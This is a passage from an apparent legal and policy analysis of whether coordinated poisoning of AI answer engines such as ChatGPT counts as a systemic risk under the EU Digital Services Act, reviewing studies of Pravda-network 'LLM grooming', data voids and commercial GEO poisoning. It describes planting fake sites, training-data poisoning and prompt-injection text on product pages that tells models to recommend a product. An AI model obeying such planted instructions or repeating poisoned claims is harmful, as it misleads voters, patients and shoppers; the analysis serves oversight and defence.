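**A learned claim repeated without a search.** Whether the duties cover this case depends on which reading is right. If the wide reading is right, they do, even though the model may have learned the claim years before the duties began. Article 34 concerns risks from the service as it now works, and a model trained in 2025 still shapes the answers it gives in 2027. The Act's text also supports examining the training data. According to PPC Land's *Systemic risk*, Article 34(2) lists data-related practices among the factors that providers must weigh. The phrase is broad enough to include how OpenAI collects and filters text for training, though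 legislators in 2022 may have been thinking mostly of data about users.

Even on the wide reading, the DSA covers training data only through its effects on a designated service. If a developer trains a model on poisoned text but never uses the model in such a service, Article 34 requires nothing. The AI Act's duties for model providers do not depend on designation under the DSA.

**A learned claim that affects a search.** ChatGPT can search and still give a wrong answer because of what the model learned earlier. If the model has learned the frost claim, it might rewrite a general question about the rival's heat pumps as a query about their failures in cold weather, which brings up the planted pages. It might also fetch an independent test that contradicts the claim and give the test little weight. Even the narrow reading covers this answer, because the user asked for a search.

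Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that Article 34 allows scrutiny of the model whether or not the chat function is covered. The model's design, from training data to the ranking of output, affects the information people receive, and recital 84 names algorithmic amplification and curation as a source of systemic risk. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to leave training data out of its assessment even if the Commission accepted the narrow reading, though it could limit the assessment to the data's effects on answers that involve a search.

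**An answer through another company's product.** Many companies build assistants on OpenAI's models through its API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. Hoeijmakers notes that the designation does not automatically make the API a very large search engine. If a heat pump retailer's own assistant repeats the frost claim, the retailer provides that service, and it has far fewer than 45 million users. Nobody then has a DSA duty to assess the risk of that answer, although ChatGPT might have given the same one. OpenAI's work on ChatGPT could still help the retailer's customers if it involves retraining a model that OpenAI also offers through the API, but a filter in ChatGPT would not affect the retailer's assistant.

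When the other product belongs to a designated service, the provider of that service has the duty. X must assess Grok as part of its platform. A social network that built in OpenAI's model would likewise have to assess that model, even though it had probably never seen the training data.

ChatGPT can also appear under its own name inside another product, as in the direct integration with Apple's assistant Siri that Lorente and Gardhouse mention. If Siri passes a question to ChatGPT, OpenAI's service produces the answer and Apple's interface displays it. Someone who uses ChatGPT this way may not count towards the threshold, because Article 3(q) refers to the search engine's own interface, but Article 34 also covers risks from the use made of a service. Office versions of ChatGPT are harder to classify. DSA Observatory's *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA* explains that business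 users count as recipients under the Act, so selling to companies does not in itself take a version of ChatGPT outside the rules. OpenAI might still argue that a version limited to a company's own files is a separate service.

### Evidence for each route

A complaint about a false answer will often consist of a screenshot, which seldom shows how the claim got into the answer. A link to a planted page suggests that ChatGPT fetched the page live, but a missing link proves little because ChatGPT's citations can be incomplete. OpenAI's record of the answer, if it has kept one, should show whether ChatGPT searched, what queries it sent, which pages it gave the model and which version of the model replied.

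If the manufacturer put up its first page after OpenAI had finished collecting the model's training data, including data for later updates, the model cannot have learned the claim from the campaign. If the dates leave the possibility open, an investigator can ask the same question many times with search switched off. A claim that keeps appearing comes from the model, but the model may have made it up. A model might invent a weakness in cold weather, but it is unlikely to invent the same fictitious testing institute that appears on the planted pages. Finding that institute's name in the training data would come close to proving that the model learned the claim from the campaign.

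To check whether a learned claim affected a search, the investigator can rerun the model on the same fetched pages with the rival's name replaced by an invented one. If the model now accepts the independent test it had dismissed, something it learned about the rival probably changed its answer. The experiment can't show whether the model learned this from planted pages or from honest bad reviews, so the training data matters too.

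When an answer appears in another company's product, the investigator first needs to know whose service the user was dealing with. The terms of use and the company's contract with OpenAI should show this. OpenAI may have the technical records of the request and the model's reply, while the retailer knows what instructions it gave the assistant and, if it ran the search itself, which pages the assistant read.

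## Deciding whether coordinated poisoning is a systemic risk

Even if an investigator proves that a planted page put a false claim into ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI may have no duty under the DSA to act on it. Most false answers are not a systemic risk, because the harm must fall into one of the four categories in Article 34(1) and be severe or probable enough to matter in the Union, or at least in one member state.

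### Which group the harm belongs to

Of the four groups of systemic risk in Article 34(1), only illegal content, in point (a), requires a breach of another law. The DSA does not define what is illegal, so a regulator must identify an EU or national law that the content breaches, but it need not also show that the content did further damage. The other three groups concern "actual or foreseeable negative effects", which lawful content can also have. Recital 84 therefore directs providers to consider "information which is not illegal, but contributes to the systemic risks", particularly misleading or deceptive content.

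Poisoning can harm several of the fundamental rights in Article 34(1)(b), such as consumer protection and freedom of information, which includes media pluralism. If one operator runs fifty sites that pose as independent local newspapers, an answer engine may present that operator's view as widely held. Recital 81 also mentions methods of "hampering competition", which fits a company planting false claims about a rival. Harm to elections falls under point (c) and harm to health under point (d).

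Neither Article 34 nor Article 35 mentions disinformation. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* points out that the term appears only in recitals, as an example, and that the consensus that disinformation is a key systemic risk came from years of discussion among experts. OpenAI could therefore correctly argue that spreading falsehoods is not a systemic risk in itself, but a falsehood that misleads voters or patients has effects that Article 34(1) lists. The recitals on disinformation also carry more weight here than recital 119 of the AI Act, because the same legislators adopted them together with the Article they explain.

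*Recurrent and prominent systemic risks in the EU* (2026), the European Fact-Checking Standards Network's submission to the European Board for Digital Services, places disinformation in all four groups of systemic risk. That may be true of disinformation in general, but a particular campaign usually belongs to one or two. A regulator has to decide which, because each group requires different evidence.

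### Manipulation as a factor

In the text that the Council of the European Union adopted, Article 34(2) requires providers to analyse "whether and how" the risks in Article 34(1) depend on "intentional manipulation of their service, including by inauthentic use or automated exploitation". Manipulation can therefore worsen a listed risk but is not itself one.

Article 34(2) treats manipulation as acting on the risks in Article 34(1), which makes little sense if manipulation is one of those risks. This is a reason not to count manipulation as a fifth group of risks, even though Article 34(1) arguably leaves room for one by referring to "any systemic risks" and giving the four groups only as a minimum.

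Successful manipulation is therefore not enough to create a systemic risk. If a village's tourist office planted pages until ChatGPT called the local oak the oldest tree in Europe, no voter, patient or shopper would be harmed, and OpenAI could leave the manipulation out of its list of systemic risks.

A regulator also doesn't need to prove manipulation to establish a risk. EFCSN describes how Grok repeated a false claim about genuine footage of an attack on a school in Minab during the first week of the war in Iran, and added incorrect evidence for it. The claim was already circulating on social media, and EFCSN reports no sign that anyone had aimed it at Grok. A provider has to assess the risk of such answers whether the falsehood came from a hostile state, a careless blogger or the model itself. The regulator therefore doesn't have to identify who ran a campaign, which is often the hardest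 part of an investigation.

Where manipulation is plausible, however, the provider has to examine it, even if it then concludes that the effect is small. A poor assessment can itself be an infringement. According to the European Board for Digital Services, the first non-compliance decision under the risk assessment rules, issued against the shopping platform Temu on 28 May 2026, was for failing to diligently assess the risk of illegal products.

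### Whether planted pages manipulate the service

People who poison answer engines usually publish on their own websites. They may never open ChatGPT, so OpenAI may have no account to suspend. It is therefore debatable whether they manipulate OpenAI's service or only the web pages it draws on.

The narrow reading starts from the two forms of manipulation in Article 34(2). Inauthentic use and automated exploitation both suggest that someone interacts with the service, and lawyers often interpret a general term in light of the examples that follow it. Recital 84 gives similar examples: fake accounts, bots and deceptive use. Recital 79 refers to misuse "by the recipients of the service", while recital 77 leaves the owners of indexed websites out of the user count because they "do not actively engage with the service". There is also a practical worry that, because every company and political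 party publishes pages in the hope that search engines will show them, treating this as manipulation would cover almost everyone with a website.

The wording supports the wide reading better. The word "including" marks the two forms as examples. Recital 84 introduces its list with "for example" and refers to "coordinated manipulation and use" of services, which suggests that a person can manipulate a service without using it. Recital 80, on responsibility for illegal activity, mentions the owners of indexed websites separately from the service's recipients, so legislators knew that a search engine's risks can begin on other people's sites.

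The strongest reason against the narrow reading is that Article 34(2) applies to search engines as well as platforms. People don't post on Google Search, and apart from tricks such as automated clicks, they manipulate it by changing pages and links elsewhere. Under the narrow reading, this passage would therefore have very little effect on search engines.

Search companies already treat such pages as manipulation. In its report under the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a set of voluntary commitments that the EU has tied to the DSA, Google says that many of the deceptive tactics in the Code do not arise on search engines, but that its ranking counters inauthentic domains and inauthentic coordination. It defines spam as including content designed to "game search systems". Ticong (2026), in *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, reports that Google's spam policies now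 expressly cover attempts to manipulate generative AI responses, a change that followed a BBC investigation which found that misleading web pages can influence AI Overviews and other major chatbots. A company's policy cannot settle what an EU regulation means, but OpenAI would find it hard to argue that planting pages is not manipulation of a search service in the ordinary sense.

EU officials have come close to the wide reading without clearly adopting it. In 2024 the Commission demanded internal documents from Microsoft about generative AI in Bing. EUbusiness reported that the Commission's suspicions included "automated manipulation of services that can mislead voters". That phrase could cover planted pages, but it could equally mean bots that use the service to produce propaganda. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Cooperate to detect 'LLM grooming,' EU official tells AI companies* that the EU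 official Chiara Zannini urged developers to work together to identify attempts to groom their models. That appeal is weaker than a claim that the DSA already requires such cooperation.

Because Article 34(2) refers to "intentional" manipulation, it does not treat everyone with a website as a manipulator. A manufacturer manipulates ChatGPT if it runs forty sites under invented names to create a false appearance of agreement, but not if it publishes an accurate product page and hopes ChatGPT finds it. Microsoft reports that it cannot feasibly distinguish spam that spreads disinformation from other spam on Bing. Article 34(2) would not require it to, because the test is whether someone intended to manipulate the service, whatever their motive. Motive becomes relevant when the provider decides which group of harms is at stake.

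Article 34(2) also mentions the rapid and wide spread of information that is incompatible with the provider's terms and conditions, but this may not cover poisoning. Article 3(u) defines terms and conditions as clauses governing the contract between a provider and the recipients of its service. A poisoner may have no contract with OpenAI, and a spam policy addressed to website owners may not qualify as terms and conditions.

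If a court chose the narrow reading, OpenAI would still have to assess most of the same harm. The software that picks pages and the model that summarises them are algorithmic systems, whose design Article 34(2)(a) covers. Accepting agreement among forty new sites as proof is a weakness in that design, whoever owns the sites. But OpenAI could leave out how campaigns coordinate and adapt, and describe the problem as unreliable sources. Measures against unreliable sources may do little against an opponent who changes tactics.

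### How large the risk must be

The DSA does not define "systemic". Article 34 requires providers to consider severity and probability, and recital 79 suggests looking at whether the harm could affect many people, whether it is irreversible, and how difficult it would be to restore the earlier situation.

An example with invented shares shows how the severity of harm can outweigh the number of people affected. ChatGPT search has 185.6 million monthly users in the EU. Suppose that one in a thousand asks about heat pumps each month, that planted pages change the answer for 10% of them, and that 5% of those then buy a worse unit. That gives 928 buyers a month. If each loses 500 euros, the monthly damage is 464,000 euros, and the buyers could in principle get their money back.

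If one user in ten thousand asked about treatment for a certain cancer and the other shares stayed the same, only about 93 people a month would act on the planted advice. But if the advice is to give up chemotherapy, some of them would die, so this is the more serious risk under the criteria in recital 79. Both results depend heavily on the 10%, which a provider would have to replace with measurements.

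Providers assess risks rather than single incidents. A campaign for one brand of heat pump may be too small to count, but the practice may qualify as a systemic risk if hundreds of sellers copy it. If a competitor defames a plumber through planted pages, the plumber may have a good case in a national court, but harm to one person's reputation is not a systemic risk.

A campaign with a small audience can still pose a systemic risk. Article 34(2) requires platforms to consider regional and linguistic aspects, "including when specific to a Member State". A campaign in Estonian could reach only about a million people and still affect a national election. Effects outside the EU do not count, however, because Article 34(1) covers systemic risks "in the Union". Propaganda that targets only American voters would not be covered, even if a European company hosted the pages.

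It is harder to measure how many people a campaign reaches through answer engines than through social networks, where posts often have public view counts. *Application of the Risk Management Framework to Russian disinformation campaigns* (2023) estimated that the Kremlin's social media campaign reached at least 165 million people and received at least 16 billion views in the first year of the full-scale war. Nobody outside OpenAI can produce a comparable figure for a claim in ChatGPT's answers, because each answer goes to one person and there is no public count.

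### Four campaigns

Each of the following campaigns has a version that probably meets the test and a version that probably doesn't.

| Campaign | Main group of harm | Probably a systemic risk | Probably not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election propaganda | Civic discourse and elections | Dozens of sites give a false voting date before a national election | Many sites publish harsh but lawful opinions about a party |
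| Copies of a sanctioned outlet | Illegal content | Answers regularly reproduce or link to copies of the outlet's articles | An answer reports one of the outlet's claims and names the source |
| Planted product recommendations | Consumer protection | Many sellers use fake reviews to distort advice on expensive purchases | One seller exaggerates on its own product page |
| Health scam | Public health and physical well-being | Fake clinics persuade patients to abandon effective treatment | A tea merchant makes vague claims about wellness |

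**Election propaganda.** Among the risks to elections, the European Board for Digital Services lists the large-scale spread of wrong voting dates, baseless claims of fraud and incorrect information on who may vote. A false date is easy to check, and correcting it restricts nobody's opinion. But the Board also warns that the group of risks to civic discourse is "not a catch-all category" and that people have to tolerate lawful political statements they find controversial. If a campaign pushes only opinions, the better argument for treating it as a systemic risk is that it deceives people about who is speaking. Fifty sites with one owner can damage media pluralism even if every article on them is lawful, and the Board accepts that coordinated disinformation campaigns could have this effect.

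A provider also has to distinguish poisoning from its own errors. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit that works on elections, told the Board that several chatbots answered basic questions about candidates, parties and voting rules with inaccurate or invented information. None consistently referred users to official sources. This is good evidence of a risk to elections, but it doesn't show that anyone manipulated the chatbots.

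**Copies of a sanctioned outlet.** After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU prohibited operators from broadcasting, or helping to broadcast, the content of listed Russian outlets such as RT and Sputnik. The ban applies whether or not an article is false, so even an accurate weather report on a copy of RT's site is illegal content. A regulator can therefore establish which group of harm applies by matching the text to the original. It still has to show that such copies appear in answers often enough to matter.

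The case is weaker when ChatGPT restates the article in its own words. It is unclear whether a paraphrase is still the outlet's content, and the claim may be legal. The Board notes that the law may allow the spread of such material for journalism, research or education. Sites that repackage Russian state media without copying it, as many in the Pravda network do, raise the same difficulty. EU DisinfoLab (2025), a nonprofit that studies disinformation, separates sanctioned entities from other state-linked media when it selects cases, and a regulator should do the same. For media that the EU has not sanctioned, the regulator would normally have to argue from effects on civic discourse or public security.

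**Planted product recommendations.** EU consumer law bans traders from posting fake reviews or paying others to post them, and it bans paid articles that hide the payment. A campaign that uses either method harms consumers and spreads illegal content. Recital 104, on codes of conduct, mentions coordinated operations that spread misleading information "with a purpose of obtaining economic gain", so the DSA's treatment of coordination is not limited to politics.

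The case for systemic risk is weakest on severity, because most bad purchases cost people money they can recover. The Board treats fake reviews mainly as a problem of online marketplaces, and it does not name search engines among the services most relevant to consumer protection. OpenAI could cite this to support a low rating, although people increasingly ask ChatGPT what to buy. The rival manufacturer's lost sales are not consumer harm, but they might count under fundamental rights, because the EU Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business. Article 34(1)(b) does not name that freedom, but its list of rights begins with "in particular", so it isn't complete.

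**A health scam** is the clearest of the four cases. Recital 83 refers directly to "coordinated disinformation campaigns related to public health", and the harm can be irreversible. If the scam sells an unauthorised medicine, the pages are probably illegal too. The Board describes scammers who invent doctors and certificates and reuse the same page structure and "treatment timelines" for product after product. EFCSN cites the Polish fact-checking group Pravda Association (unrelated to the Russian network), which found at least 30 social media profiles that used AI-generated experts to sell unproven supplements. Those scams operated on social media and through advertising, but the same templates would work on websites that an answer engine reads.

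Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT adds its own risk because it can give wrong health advice in an authoritative tone. They cite an estimate that visits to health information websites have fallen by 31% since June 2024. People who no longer visit those sites have fewer chances to notice that a recommended clinic does not exist. The claim of systemic risk fails where the science is unsettled or a promise is too vague to mislead anyone about treatment. A provider that suppressed every unorthodox view on diet would itself endanger freedom of expression.

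### What the European Board reports

Chapter 3 of the second report by the European Board for Digital Services groups risks as Article 34(1) does. It names recommendation and ranking systems, together with AI features such as generated summaries, as particularly relevant to civic discourse, elections and public security. This supports treating these summaries as part of the risk and not just a new way of displaying results.

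The Board reports much less on the manipulation of AI systems. On elections, it says some civil society organisations observed that chatbots may spread false information and "may be manipulated". It does not attribute this observation to providers, and it gives no example of someone planting web pages for a chatbot to find. On public health, it reports a warning from independent researchers that training data and misinterpretation by AI features can increase false health information.

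Foreign interference gets more attention. Both providers and civil society organisations identified it as a systemic risk, including coordinated inauthentic behaviour "both on- and off-platform". EFCSN highlights the same finding in its response to the report. "Off-platform" could cover planted websites, and it supports the argument that manipulation need not take place on the service itself. But the Board's examples are mostly botnets and activity across several platforms, so it may have meant only other social networks.

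One example in the chapter does connect with answer engines. Wikipedia's operator warns in its risk assessment that political actors could coordinate campaigns to insert misleading content into articles. Answer engines draw on Wikipedia, so one such campaign could create a risk for two designated services. Wikipedia's operator would have to assess the misleading content, and OpenAI would have to assess ChatGPT's reliance on it.

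The Board's account is a weak basis for deciding what counts as a systemic risk. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the Board's first report mainly because the Board largely compiled others' submissions and did not carry out the risk-based analysis that the DSA calls for. The second report has the same limitation, since it mostly records what providers and outside organisations identified. A risk that few of them have examined will therefore get little space, however serious it is.

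Providers' own ratings need similar caution. Microsoft reports that Bing's second and third yearly assessments gave a "Low" rating to the risks to civic discourse, public health and public security that remained after Bing's countermeasures. It also reports that Bing took part in rapid response systems for elections in Germany, Romania, Portugal and Poland and received no notifications. But outsiders can report only what they see, and a planted claim in a generated answer may be visible to only one user. Microsoft also says it cannot tell disinformation spam from other spam, so its count of blocked spam cannot support the ratings. Supporting them would require tests of how often planted claims get through.

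## Measuring how often planted claims reach answers

Researchers have run such tests since at least 2024, and their headline rates range from 5% of answers to about 70%, mainly because they asked different questions and counted different things as failures. In its first risk assessment, OpenAI has to estimate how probable each harm is, and it could find a published study to support almost any estimate.

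### The first audit of the Pravda network

Most of the research concerns Russian campaigns, above all the Pravda network. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reports in its audit *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network started in April 2022 and grew to about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries. The French agency Viginum traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. By one estimate, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and the website Pulse-Z reports up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025.

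These sites have few readers. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The operators publish so much for so few readers that they are probably targeting machines, though a network that had failed to find an audience would show the same figures. The closest thing to a statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told a roundtable there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan has his own fake news sites, and NewsGuard presents no evidence that he directs the Pravda network.

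NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to them in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting past the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the false claim that President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's Truth Social app in Ukraine, where the app had never been available.

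The 33% rate includes answers that repeated a claim with a warning to be cautious, and a third of the requests were written as if by a propagandist. The rate also doesn't show that the claims came from Pravda sites, because those sites copy them from state media and influencers that chatbots can also find directly. Only 56 answers, or 12%, linked to Pravda articles, and some of those answers debunked the claim. The systems tested are also out of date, since NewsGuard used ChatGPT-4o and by July 2026 was testing ChatGPT-5.5.

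### Grooming or data voids

A few weeks after NewsGuard published its audit, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a repetition rate of 5% for similar claims. They attribute most of the repetitions to data voids, topics on which little reliable material exists. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic has to use whatever pages there are.

The researchers put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025, running four separate sessions of each chatbot in both Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, or 8%, but only four of those used the link to support the claim.

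Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned claims that major outlets had widely debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of the links, and the prompts based on obscure stories produced the other 20. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of questions. Since the links appeared where mainstream coverage was missing, they conclude that the chatbots used these pages because better sources weren't available. They argue that users see a planted falsehood only when they ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards also fail.

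This is a good argument against the idea that the network has changed what chatbots say about major subjects. It is weaker against the idea that planting pages works, because a sensible campaign would choose topics without competing coverage. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could do this, but reply that the Pravda network republishes everything, whether or not Western media have covered it. Republishing everything in dozens of languages still reaches topics without competing coverage, even if nobody selects them. Fabricated events also usually lack competing coverage, because reliable outlets seldom report that something did not happen.

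*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the nonprofit Global Disinformation Index, tested chatbots with questions about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Many of those answers named the source or expressed doubt. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all 128), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all 128).

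One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral answered yes without qualification at least once.

GDI also had Claude answer with 191 suspect sites excluded from its searches. Those sites had turned up for 30 of 34 matched answers before the exclusion and turned up for one after it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim changed little (10 and 13 of 34). The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result fits NewsGuard's warning that the same falsehoods remain available elsewhere.

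NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. Grooming is therefore hard to separate from data voids in practice, because it works best where reliable sources are scarce.

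There is less evidence that planted claims reach answers through training data. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding Pravda content in Common Crawl, a public web archive that AI developers use for training. This makes the training route plausible, but developers filter such archives, and a page in the archive may have no effect on any model.

The stronger evidence concerns China. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes a 2026 study in *Nature* which found that nearly a quarter of the material about Chinese leaders and institutions in a widely used training dataset substantially overlapped with state-coordinated phrasing. Models also gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. But a government that controls much of the press in its own language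 has far more influence over training data than a network of 150 planted sites.

### How the question is put

The wording of a question can double how often answer engines link to Russian state-attributed sources. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, Maristany de las Casas (2025) put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. Each of five topics had a neutral question, a biased one, and one that demanded sources for a fixed view, for example that Ukrainian refugees were plotting terrorist attacks. Such links appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to demands for sources.

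Only two links in the ISD study led to the Pravda network. Maristany de las Casas wrote questions about the war in general, while NewsGuard based its questions on the network's own stories. A campaign can thus be nearly absent from answers to general questions and still appear often when someone asks about its claims.

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe a much larger test. Their system generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports on Ukraine, put them to five leading models and scored nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% aligned with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from those narratives, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When the models presented the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

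Greene and Shapiro blame the higher rates in earlier work mainly on small samples. But a small sample makes a rate less certain and does not by itself push it up. Their other complaint, that outsiders could not check how earlier researchers chose questions, is the better explanation. NewsGuard's regular audits show how much the choice matters. Its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that the share of answers that repeated a false claim or failed to respond fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% a month later. Chatbots can change in a month, but a new set of false claims probably accounts for much of a drop that large.

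Google made a related objection to a test that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July 2026, calling the questions rare and unrepresentative of normal use. The objection is fair for any rate based on questions that researchers wrote around planted claims. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) came closer to normal use in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, which drew 2,100 questions from same-day BBC reports over two weeks. But such a test measures general accuracy and would include a planted claim only by chance. A provider needs both a rate for questions that touch on a campaign's claims and an estimate of how often people ask them.

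### What counts as a failure

An answer that links to a propaganda site may be repeating the site's claim or exposing it. ISD counted every such link, which suits a study of sanctioned media but provides little evidence of what users came to believe. Its most worrying example was an RT article reposted by azerbaycan.com. ChatGPT cited the repost in three languages, alongside reliable sources on alleged Ukrainian war crimes, as if they were equivalent.

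An answer that does not endorse a planted claim can still mislead by linking to a site that makes it. Alyukov and colleagues examined the 30 answers that linked to Pravda sites without supporting the claim. Two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with disinformation, and the rest presented the site as one source among "conflicting reports". Only one answer expressly called a Pravda site a source of disinformation.

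The same set of answers can produce very different rates, depending on which answers count as failures. Researchers at the British think tank Demos tested five models in English, French and German on 50 narratives from the Foundation to Battle Injustice (r-FBI), a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin and sanctioned by the EU. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of answers endorsed r-FBI's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated its reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way, and 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. Counting that last group as failures too would raise the rate to 47.5%.

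Answers with caveats are similarly hard to score. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. The chatbot attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could not find official confirmation. NPR counted mixed answers like this as failures, but still found that six chatbots debunked false claims in about three-quarters of cases. AI summaries on search pages did worse. Google's debunked most of the claims, and Bing's failed to debunk most of them, though they appeared for fewer than half of the questions.

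| Study | Distinct material | Answers | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims | 450 | Repeats the claim, even with a caution | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts | 416 | Confirms the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15 questions, five languages | 300 | Links to a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien | 50 narratives | 3,000 | Serves the propagandist's aim | 16.6% |
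| NPR, chatbots only | 15 false claims, 30 questions | 180 | Fails to debunk clearly | About 25% |
| GDI | Questions on data voids | 256 | Repeats the claim, even when it adds doubt | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions | Nearly 90,000 | Aligns with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

### Language and search

English results are often a poor guide to other languages. Lin and Blachez tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China claims and found that the chatbots repeated the claims in 24% of English answers and 33% of Mandarin answers. These figures exclude prompts written as if by propagandists. The rate was 35% for claims about Taiwan and 20% for claims about the West, probably because few international outlets cover Taiwanese local news. The chatbots tested include ChatGPT-5.5 but also Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, which are older than the Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that Demos tested.

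In an earlier NewsGuard audit in seven languages, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, found that chatbots repeated a false claim or failed to respond over half the time in Russian and Chinese. Democracy Reporting International's *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025) reports significantly more errors about elections in languages other than English. Greene and Shapiro, working with the University of Pennsylvania, found that every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish on questions about voting in the 2026 US election.

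However, English answers don't always repeat the fewest false claims. Euronews (2025) reports a test by the newspaper *Les Echos* in which Mistral's assistant repeated false claims about France and its president in 58% of English answers and 31% of French ones. More reliable reporting on French politics exists in French, so the data void was probably in English. ISD found little difference among the five languages it tested, all widely spoken. A provider therefore can't infer the rate for Estonian or Maltese from English, and would have to measure it on local topics.

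Web search gives a chatbot access to corrections as well as planted pages, and it makes the chatbot more willing to answer. In *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims in response to 18% of questions in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined fell from 31% to zero as they gained access to the live web, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Among the questions they answered in 2024, the rate of false claims was 18 ÷ 69, or 26%, so part of the increase came from chatbots answering questions they used to decline.

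Tests through an API may not reflect the product people use. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested GPT-4.1 Mini, a model that was available only to developers and that OpenAI has since retired. Mistral likewise distinguished the raw model in the study from its finished assistant. The objection has some merit, because the DSA applies to ChatGPT and not to every model OpenAI sells, but it also means outsiders need a practical way to test the product itself at scale.

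The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* is hostile to the Demos study throughout but makes two useful criticisms. Demos did not check whether the models had retrieved r-FBI's claims or reproduced them from training data. It also treated settings that let AI crawlers copy whole pages as a sign of deliberate targeting, although a common WordPress plugin applies such a setting by default and Demos's own site has it too. In the summary *AI Manipulation*, lead researcher Miller (2026) says the answers cited r-FBI's material through 437 different links. That makes retrieval likely in many cases, but it doesn't explain the answers without links. Asking every question once with search on and once with it off would have given separate rates for retrieval and training data.

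### Commercial campaigns

Published evidence on commercial poisoning consists mostly of demonstrations. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes one by China Central Television, in which an industry insider invented a fitness wristband with impossible specifications and used special software to write more than ten fake articles about it. Within days, two AI models ranked the wristband highly. This is more serious than a model repeating the fake articles when asked about the invented brand by name. A question about the brand meets a data void, since nobody else has written about it, but in a ranking of wristbands the fake product had to compete with real ones that reviewers had tested.

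The broadcast proves that the method can work, but one success is not enough to estimate how often it does. The same is true of a test by the company Lasso Security in which researchers influenced AI answers through public web content, described in *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026).

In some laboratory studies, an attacker adds text to a product page instructing the model to recommend the product, a technique called prompt injection. The strongest attacks put the product at the top of the model's list about 80% of the time. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, point out that these experiments give the doctored page directly to the model. In a real answer engine, the search system first has to find the page and rank it high enough for the model to see.

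The chance of a manipulated answer is the chance that a doctored page reaches the model multiplied by the chance that the model follows it. If the page reached the model for 5% of shoppers' questions, an 80% success rate would mean that 4% of answers were manipulated (0.05 × 0.80). The 5% is hypothetical, and the real figure would vary greatly from product to product. OpenAI could measure it from its records of which pages ChatGPT retrieved, but outsiders can see only the pages ChatGPT cites.

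### From a sample to a rate

Suppose a tester draws 300 distinct questions at random from a large collection of questions about known planted claims, and ChatGPT repeats the claim in 15 answers. The measured rate is 15 ÷ 300 = 5%. Another 300 questions would probably give a slightly different rate, so the tester should report a range. The Wilson method, a standard formula that works well for small percentages, gives a 95% interval of 3.1% to 8.1%. If the tester repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate for the collection.

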